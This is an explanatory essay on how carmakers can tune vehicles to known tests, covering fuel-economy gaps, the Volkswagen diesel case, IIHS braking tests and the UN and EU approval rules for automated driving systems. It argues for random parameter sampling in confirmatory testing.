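A constant gap could just mean that the laboratory cycle is gentler than real traffic. A growing gap under the same type of test needs another explanation. An obvious one is that manufacturers tuned cars to the cycle, since an engine can be made especially economical at the speeds and accelerations in it. But drivers may also have started to drive faster, or to use more equipment that consumes fuel on the road and is switched off in the laboratory. The growth is evidence of tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the gap tuning caused.

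From 2017, the EU replaced the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which was designed to represent real driving better. ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* puts this gap at 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018 and says it had reached 14 per cent by 2022. The analysis, from ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024), used data from about 162,600 cars whose owners recorded their fuel consumption on a German website.

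The initial drop was mostly a change in the official figures, since a new test procedure does not by itself make a car use less fuel. The later rise looks like the old pattern starting again, but its size is uncertain. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent for 2021 to 2023 in data from the same website. They also used a much larger source, covering about 8 million cars including plug-in hybrids: the fuel meters that new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021. For combustion-engine cars, including ordinary hybrids, the meter data show a gap of 18 per cent in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2023. Data were available for 41 per cent of such cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023, so later data could still change the one-point rise.

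Plug-in hybrids show a far larger gap, with a different cause. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on average. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the official procedure, which overestimates how much people drive on electricity. For example, a plug-in hybrid might emit nothing in electric mode and 150 grams per kilometre with the engine running. If the procedure assumes 85 per cent electric driving, the official value is 22.5 grams. If owners drive on electricity only 25 per cent of the time, the real value is 112.5 grams, five times as much, even though the car performs in each mode as it did in the laboratory.

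In the terms used for cut-ins, the plug-in hybrid's test has the wrong exposure distribution. Correcting the error requires measuring how people use the cars and changing the weights, rather than running more tests or choosing speeds at random. A manufacturer can still benefit from the error by selling more plug-in hybrids, because its official average emissions fall further than its real emissions.

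The European Environment Agency describes the on-board meters as a way to check that the laboratory values remain representative. Díaz and colleagues also want the EU to lower a manufacturer's future CO2 targets in proportion to any growth in its gap. A manufacturer would then gain little from improvements that appear only in the laboratory. A similar check on automated vehicles would take far more driving, because serious collisions are very rare, whereas a fuel meter records data on every kilometre.

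### The diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

The gap in CO2 emissions grew over many years and across many manufacturers. For nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, researchers found much larger discrepancies in individual diesel cars. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They used set routes in California with varied driving conditions, and took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* notes that two of the three were also tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. For those two, researchers could compare the same car in both settings without worrying that one example of the model was in worse condition than another.

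Two of the cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. Slightly harder acceleration could not explain such large differences. The cause was software that recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only during it. The road measurements alone could not show this, because a fault or a design that worked poorly outside laboratory conditions could also have caused the high emissions.

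The researchers had chosen their routes in advance. They could expose the problem without random sampling, just by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The same routes would have become less useful if they had been made a new official test.

In Europe, a working group was already preparing to add a road test to type approval. ICCT (2014) combined measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, covering more than 140 hours of driving, and members of that group supplied most of the European data. The resulting test, Real Driving Emissions, became part of type approval in 2017. The car drives on public roads with portable measuring equipment. Its speeds depend on the traffic, so no two trips are identical and a manufacturer can no longer prepare for one fixed pattern of speeds.

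The rules still limit factors such as temperature, altitude, driving style and the mix of town and motorway driving, much like the ranges of a logical scenario. Varying the trip within these limits gives a manufacturer a reason to control emissions throughout the permitted conditions, but not on a day colder than the rules allow. The CO2 figures above do not measure how well the road test has worked, because the test limits pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, while official CO2 values still come from the laboratory.

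### Emergency braking in six fixed cases

Automatic emergency braking is closer to automated driving than a door pillar or an exhaust system, because the car has to detect a hazard and respond to it. IIHS sent manufacturers its test protocol for braking for pedestrians in November 2018, a few months before it published the first ratings. The protocol has three situations, each at two speeds:

- An adult crosses the road, with the car travelling at 20 or 40 km/h.
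- A child runs out from behind parked vehicles, with the car at the same speeds.
- An adult stands in the lane near the edge of the road, facing away from traffic, with the car at 40 or 60 km/h.

IIHS runs each of the six cases five times, in daylight and clear weather on a dry road, and awards points for the average reduction in speed. The test set is fixed, and even at a tested speed, five runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 45 per cent on the failure rate.

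The 2019 RAV4 avoided the collision in five of the six cases. In the other, it slowed from 60 km/h to about 23 km/h before hitting the adult dummy in the lane. It still received the highest rating, "superior". A buyer who knows only the rating might expect the car to stop in all six.

The collision in the 60 km/h test does not suggest that Toyota tuned the car to 40 km/h. At the same deceleration, stopping from 60 km/h takes more than twice the distance needed from 40 km/h. A car that only just stops from 40 km/h would, if it started at 60 km/h, still be travelling at about 45 km/h after the same braking distance. The RAV4 was travelling considerably slower than that when it collided.

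Darkness is harder to account for, because headlights differ between versions of the same model. On a gentle right-hand bend, the low beams of the 2019 RAV4 lit the right edge of the road for 99 metres with an optional adaptive package, but for only 55 metres on most other versions. A car at 100 km/h covers 55 metres in about two seconds. If the car's braking system relies on a camera, its performance at night could depend on which version the customer bought, even though the same daytime rating applies to all of them.

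Insurance claims provide evidence from outside the test track. A 2017 analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with IIHS, found 35 per cent fewer pedestrian injury claims for Subarus with pedestrian detection than for the same models without it. Subaru could not have tuned these cars to the IIHS pedestrian rating because the rating did not yet exist. The systems therefore appear to have helped in real traffic, but this average can hide large differences between conditions. If 40 per cent of the claims came from daytime crashes, a system that prevented 80 per cent of those and only 5 per cent of the others would also reduce claims by 35 per cent.

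Cars can also differ widely when there is no rating to prepare for. Before IIHS rated lane-keeping systems, its researchers made four cars drift towards the edge of their lane on a public road at 80 km/h, 80 times each. Where the lane marking was solid, a Volvo S90 never crossed it by more than 35 cm, and a Chevrolet Malibu stayed within that limit in 80 per cent of trials. A Honda Accord and a Ford Fusion did so in fewer than 20 per cent. A car that brakes badly for a pedestrian in unusual clothing may similarly have a weak system rather than one tuned to the rating.

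The RAV4 crash tests suggest a way to distinguish better braking in general from tuning to the test. Researchers could take models developed before and after IIHS released the pedestrian protocol and test both generations at 20 and 40 km/h in daylight, and also at 30 km/h, at night and with differently dressed dummies. If the newer cars had improved equally in all these conditions, the rating would have encouraged better braking in general. If they had improved mainly at 20 and 40 km/h in daylight, that would be good evidence of tuning.

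### From bodywork to driving software

The crash and emissions cases are evidence of how manufacturers respond to a known test, but because they concern bodywork and engines, they don't show how an ADS behaves in conditions the test doesn't cover. A stronger pillar on the left doesn't protect the right side of a car, whereas an ADS that learns to handle cut-ins from the left may also get better at cut-ins from the right. It may also fail in a case that looks almost the same to a person, as the learned driving models did when the cones were removed from a construction site.

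Toyota had to change the metal structure of the RAV4 to improve one side, and could properly improve the other side only with a new design. A developer, by contrast, can change a braking threshold in software and send the new version to every car. This makes it cheaper to repair the whole parameter space, but also to repair only the points that an assessor is known to test.

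## What test rules and rating programmes require

A manufacturer that knows which points an assessor will test can fix the vehicle's behaviour at those points alone. How easily it can find out depends on who picks the values, when they are picked, whether they are picked by chance or by judgement, whether the manufacturer learns them beforehand, and what happens after a failure. The main European and UN rules are clear about who picks the values but leave much of the rest open.

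### The lane-keeping rule

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways without driver supervision. Its test annex lists manoeuvres such as a cut-in and a stationary obstacle, but leaves many of the values open. The manufacturer first declares the limits of its system, such as the speed range. Under a clause on test parameter variation, the technical service then defines combinations of values, such as the car's speed, the type and position of the target and the curvature of the lane. It may add any other combination it considers justified.

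Where applicable, the technical service must include cases in which the system has to avoid a collision and cases in which it is not expected to. If the tests covered only the first kind, a system could pass by braking hard in those cases but fail to brake in slightly harder ones, where braking would still make the crash less severe. The manufacturer must therefore also show that the system does not unreasonably change its strategy once a collision becomes unavoidable.

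The pass criteria apply to any combination of values within the system's declared limits. Without such criteria, an assessor could not use new values, because the rule would define a pass only for the cases it listed.

The technical service records the values it used so that others can repeat the test. But the clause does not require it to choose the values at a particular time or keep them secret. The technical service could send the manufacturer the list a month ahead and still comply, giving the manufacturer time to tune the system to those values.

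### The EU rule for fully automated vehicles

Part 3 of Annex III to Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 likewise requires the pass criteria to hold for all safety-relevant combinations of parameters. For example, one formula gives the time-to-collision (TTC) boundary for cut-ins at every relative speed. The approval authority defines the combinations tested, and the tester records the values so that the test can be repeated. The listed scenarios are a minimum.

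The rule also covers more than speeds and gaps. The European Commission includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability in its definition of critical scenarios, such as heavy rain or a low sun that dazzles the cameras. An authority can therefore repeat an ordinary cut-in test with a low sun shining into the cameras.

No authority can test every combination, so the rule also requires the manufacturer to explain in its application how it selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios and which methods and tools it used. Assessors can use this information to look for gaps. For example, if the documents show simulated cut-ins at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, an assessor can test at 35 and 45 km/h.

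The European Commission also provides for a software identification number, which the manufacturer defines for the parts of the software that matter for approval. If the authority records this number before it chooses any parameter values, it can later check that the tested version is the one the manufacturer had frozen. The number does not prevent software changes, and the manufacturer defines it, so the authority has to understand which changes would alter it.

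### Valet parking

The 2026 amendment adds separate tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user at no more than 30 km/h. Until then, the EU allowed fully automated vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission now allows approval of unlimited numbers for valet parking, so a flaw that the tests miss could reach many more cars.

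In one test, the assessor places a small object in the car's path and checks that the car stops. The amendment lists eight places for the object, as far as they apply to the car park:

- centrally in the path, at least one vehicle length from the parking space
- centrally in the path behind a curve, and behind a curve on a ramp
- on the upper part of a downward ramp and the lower part of an upward ramp, within a metre of where the slope becomes constant
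- on the flat area after a downward ramp and after an upward ramp, within a metre of where it becomes flat
- in the centre of a parking space

These places are well chosen because a sensor that points straight ahead may scan above an object at the foot of a ramp. But every manufacturer can read the list. A system that detects objects in the first metre after a ramp but misses them between 1.2 and 2 metres would pass all four ramp tests that specify the first metre. The approval authority can guard against this because it is allowed to require tests under additional conditions and request additional scenarios from within the ODD.

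The manufacturer also selects the relevant scenarios from the list according to its ODD, while the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testing with this object shows whether the system meets its own specification, but not whether that specification is good enough. If a manufacturer declared an object the size of a standing child, the test would not show how the car reacts to a crouching child. An authority could cover this case by asking for an additional scenario, but only if someone anticipated it.

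Other parts of the list specify almost no values. In one test, an object must cross the car's path in a way that creates "a high risk of collision", and in another, a second vehicle must reach a junction at about the same time as the car. Two authorities could therefore run very different tests under the same heading, one with a dummy that walks out slowly and the other with a dummy that runs. This makes the test harder to predict, but also makes results from different authorities harder to compare.

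### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two instruments because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

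Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it would enter into force the same day, around 30 January 2027. Reports that the new rules would take effect about a month after the June vote are wrong for this regulation, because the objection period had not started by then. The regulation will not apply from that date in countries that object or announce they will not begin applying it then.

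The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that the forum's vote establishes such a regulation. Each party is then expected to start a process to bring all or part of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The regulation has therefore existed since the vote, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that have adopted it. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that China told the drafting body in January 2026 that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

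### More weight on evidence than on tests

The two UN instruments give fixed tests a smaller role than older vehicle rules do. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that fixed test procedures with pass or fail limits counted for less in the drafts than the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and its monitoring of vehicles in service and reports on them. The minutes appear in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control hazards, from design to daily operation. The safety case is the same kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribes no single performance threshold.

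*Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) argues that regulators could not feasibly write track tests for every combination of driving system and operational design domain (ODD), and that such a list would need continuous updating. The slides describe scenarios that would ideally be kept in an international database, with manufacturers supplying simulation results for them. A database of exact values would be a very large fixed test set, whereas one that stored logical scenarios with parameter ranges would let assessors draw new values each time.

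With a safety case, the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence itself, so it can run many tests and build its argument around those its system passes. The UN rules limit this by requiring manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. A system overfitted to one simulator may then do noticeably worse on the track. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must also meet strict credibility criteria.

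The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, supported the global regulation but criticised several parts of the draft, including its lack of numbers. The draft required an ADS to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" without defining that driver or specifying how to demonstrate equivalence. It also set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which the association said could lead to open-ended testing. The association has an interest in lighter obligations, but the difficulty it describes is real for anyone who wants to sample parameters.

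An assessor who draws a cut-in at random needs to know what counts as a pass for that cut-in. The EU formula gives a criterion for any relative speed, but the human-driver standard gives one only after somebody works out what a competent driver would have done in that case. The draft also required that the driving behaviour of an ADS "shall not cause collisions", so after a crash the assessor has to decide who caused it. An assessor can manage that for five track tests, but for 10,000 simulated ones would need a rule that a computer can apply. The association itself recommends objective, scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria.

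The carmakers also complained that the simulation requirements were too prescriptive, in some cases covering the qualifications of individual staff. They doubted that outside testers would have the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of complex situations. If they are right, assessors will depend heavily on the manufacturer's own tests. The UN regulation includes a competence requirement for approval authorities, but the British representative explained in January 2026, in minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, that it applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to authorities in other countries that accept it.

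### Choosing the confirmatory tests

After examining the manufacturer's evidence, an assessor can check it through confirmatory testing, which is the part of the UN rules closest to parameter sampling. A late amendment to the global regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track testing apply only when someone conducts or requires such testing. This wording suits a regulation meant for countries with and without an approval authority.

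The same set of amendments turned provisional values in one table of the regulation's Annex 5 into examples. Another table in that annex, on the behaviour of other road users, describes animals as specifically as pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Fail2Drive replaced a pedestrian with an animal as one way to take learned driving models beyond their training scenarios, and an assessor can cite the annex to justify the same change. The experts postponed a decision on whether animals should also count as "other road users", partly because some of them asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects.

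A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. It is not binding, since GlobalAutoRegs describes the May 2026 draft as introducing no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the drafting body has sent a revised version to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for about two months before the World Forum adopts guidance for assessors.

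According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested in April 2026 that under this guidance the choice of tests should depend on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. These criteria help an assessor choose the most revealing cases, but they do not assign a probability to any case.

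The Commission's proposal would also allow confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Tests at or beyond the boundary are a useful check on a manufacturer that narrows its ODD to avoid hard cases. If a system is approved only for dry roads, the assessor could wet the track and see whether the vehicle detects that it is outside its ODD.

Confirmatory tests could also be virtual, as long as the simulation tools can represent the conditions being tested. One of the June amendments requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools. If a simulator cannot model spray from a truck, for example, the manufacturer must declare this, so the assessor knows that cut-ins in heavy rain need to be tested on a track or road. If nobody runs those physical tests, the assessment covers only what the simulator can model, much as it covers only the declared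 ODD.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, made two proposals, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Under the first, an assessor who finds scenarios or variations missing would have to inform the manufacturer and request more evidence under agreed protocols. Confirmatory tests would then verify that the manufacturer's testing is accurate, except for real-world tests that cannot be repeated exactly. Under the second, the assessor could decide whether variations are needed to check that the evidence is representative.

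A manufacturer's test result can be accurate without being representative of how the vehicle performs in other conditions. For example, a manufacturer might report that its vehicle stopped 1.2 metres behind the other car in a cut-in at 40 km/h. If the assessor repeats the test and measures 1.1 metres, the report was accurate. But a vehicle tuned to 40 km/h would also pass this check, so the assessor would have to vary the test, such as by running the same cut-in at 45 km/h, to detect the tuning.

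If the assessor asks for a test at 45 km/h and the manufacturer may change the software before running it, 45 km/h becomes another known point. The assessor could avoid this by requesting evidence for a range, say 40 to 50 km/h, and choosing the exact speeds only after the manufacturer has frozen the new version. An "agreed protocol" could include this step or fix every value in advance.

### Monitoring after approval

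UN News reports that under the UN rules, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. This monitoring provides new cases without anyone having to sample parameters, because real traffic produces combinations of speed, gap, weather and behaviour at their natural frequencies. Manufacturers cannot prepare for these cases as they could for a fixed list of tests.

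A large fleet can reveal flaws that track tests are likely to miss. Suppose a valet parking system fails once in 100,000 trips. Twenty test trips would have a 0.02 per cent chance of showing the flaw. If 1,500 cars each made two trips a day, the flaw would appear about once a month, and with 100,000 cars about twice a day. But these failures would happen around people who never agreed to take part in a test.

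How soon monitoring reveals a flaw also depends on what manufacturers have to report. The draft's criteria for reportable events included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considered both too broad, because someone might seek medical attention for an injury that only needs a bandage, and a damaged sensor can immobilise an otherwise sound car. But both criteria are rather narrow for detecting a flaw early. A vehicle that repeatedly brakes too late but stops a few centimetres short of a collision causes neither an injury nor a tow. Its manufacturer could find the pattern in its own data long before it showed up in injury or damage reports.

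Monitoring also gives manufacturers a reason to look beyond the approval tests, because a vehicle tuned to those tests would still produce bad reports later. The strength of this incentive depends on what authorities do with the reports. The motoring and motorsport federation FIA calls the two regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). Work on them continues. An NHTSA submission for an October 2026 drafting session, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), names possible chapters on advanced testing methods and driving through roadworks.

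### Standards and consumer ratings

A French position paper of 2020 mentioned random elements in the testing of automated vehicles, and the European emissions road test is also inherently partly random. A rule for randomised ADS tests would have to specify which elements vary and with what probabilities. Random traffic around the vehicle makes it harder to tune the vehicle to a test, but dangerous cut-ins may seldom occur.

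ISO 34505:2025 covers how to evaluate scenarios and generate test cases from them. A common method can make results from different test houses easier to compare, but it doesn't determine who chooses the parameter values or when. A manufacturer can apply the method to its own list of values, and an authority can apply it to a hidden list. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

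Consumer ratings can change faster than approval rules. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols test systems in more varied conditions than before, so manufacturers gain less by tuning a system to a few test points. But Euro NCAP publishes its protocols so that manufacturers know what it rewards, and they can still tune to the listed conditions. The added conditions help most if they are close enough together that a vehicle that handles all of them will usually handle the cases in between.

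Euro NCAP has used random sampling in a different test, which measures how well the front of a car protects a pedestrian's head. The manufacturer submits a predicted result for each point on a grid, without knowing which points will be checked. Euro NCAP then tests a random selection and corrects the score if the predictions were too optimistic. If one prediction in five were too optimistic, ten random checks would have an 11 per cent chance of missing all of them.

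Confirmatory testing of an ADS could work the same way. Suppose a manufacturer's safety case contains 10,000 simulated cut-ins. The assessor draws 59 of them at random, repeats them and gets the reported result each time. The assessor can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of the reported results are wrong. If the manufacturer had picked the 59 cases as examples, the evidence would be much weaker. Even with a random draw, the test checks only the accuracy of the listed results, so the assessor also needs to test new values to find out what happens between the listed cases.

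### An assessor's choice and a random draw

The table compares the four sets of approval rules on the five details. For Regulation 185, it includes the proposals for the guidance document, which have not been adopted.

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU 2022/1426 | EU 2026/481, valet parking | UN Regulation 185, with proposed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | Technical service | Approval authority | Manufacturer selects from the list, authority can add | Assessor |
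| When | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | After examining the manufacturer's evidence |
| Chance or judgement | Left open | Left open | Eight object positions fixed, the rest left open | Judgement, guided by the ODD and the safety case |
| Known to the maker beforehand | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | The listed cases are | Missing scenarios would be, under SAE's proposal |
| After a failure | No limit on retests in the test clause | No limit on retests in the test clause | Not specified | The failure casts doubt on the manufacturer's evidence |

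Letting the authority choose the test values deters manufacturers from tuning a vehicle to particular values, because the authority might choose a combination they neglected. But values chosen this way are not a random sample, so a pass under these rules does not support an estimate of how often the vehicle would fail.

The existing European rules would allow an authority to go further, because they require it to define the combinations and it can do so at random. An authority with time for 30 runs could choose ten that probe suspected weaknesses and draw the other 20 at random from the whole declared range. If the vehicle passes all 30, the upper bound on its failure rate is 14 per cent, based on the random runs alone. The bound would be 9.5 per cent if all 30 runs were random, and there would be no bound if the authority chose them all. The chance to test suspected weaknesses justifies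 giving up ten random runs.

Such a bound is valid only if the authority counts every attempt, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. Other parties to the 1958 agreement accept the approval without repeating the tests, so a certificate that omits two earlier failures could mislead all of them. The authority could add the number of attempts to the values it already has to record.

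Random draws might also fit American law better than an assessor's judgement does. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that US safety standards must use objective, measurable terms, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. A published range with a criterion for every point in it would meet that condition, even if nobody knew which points the government would test. A manufacturer could run its own draws from the same range and see how often its vehicle fails. It has no comparable way to predict which cases an assessor will consider revealing.
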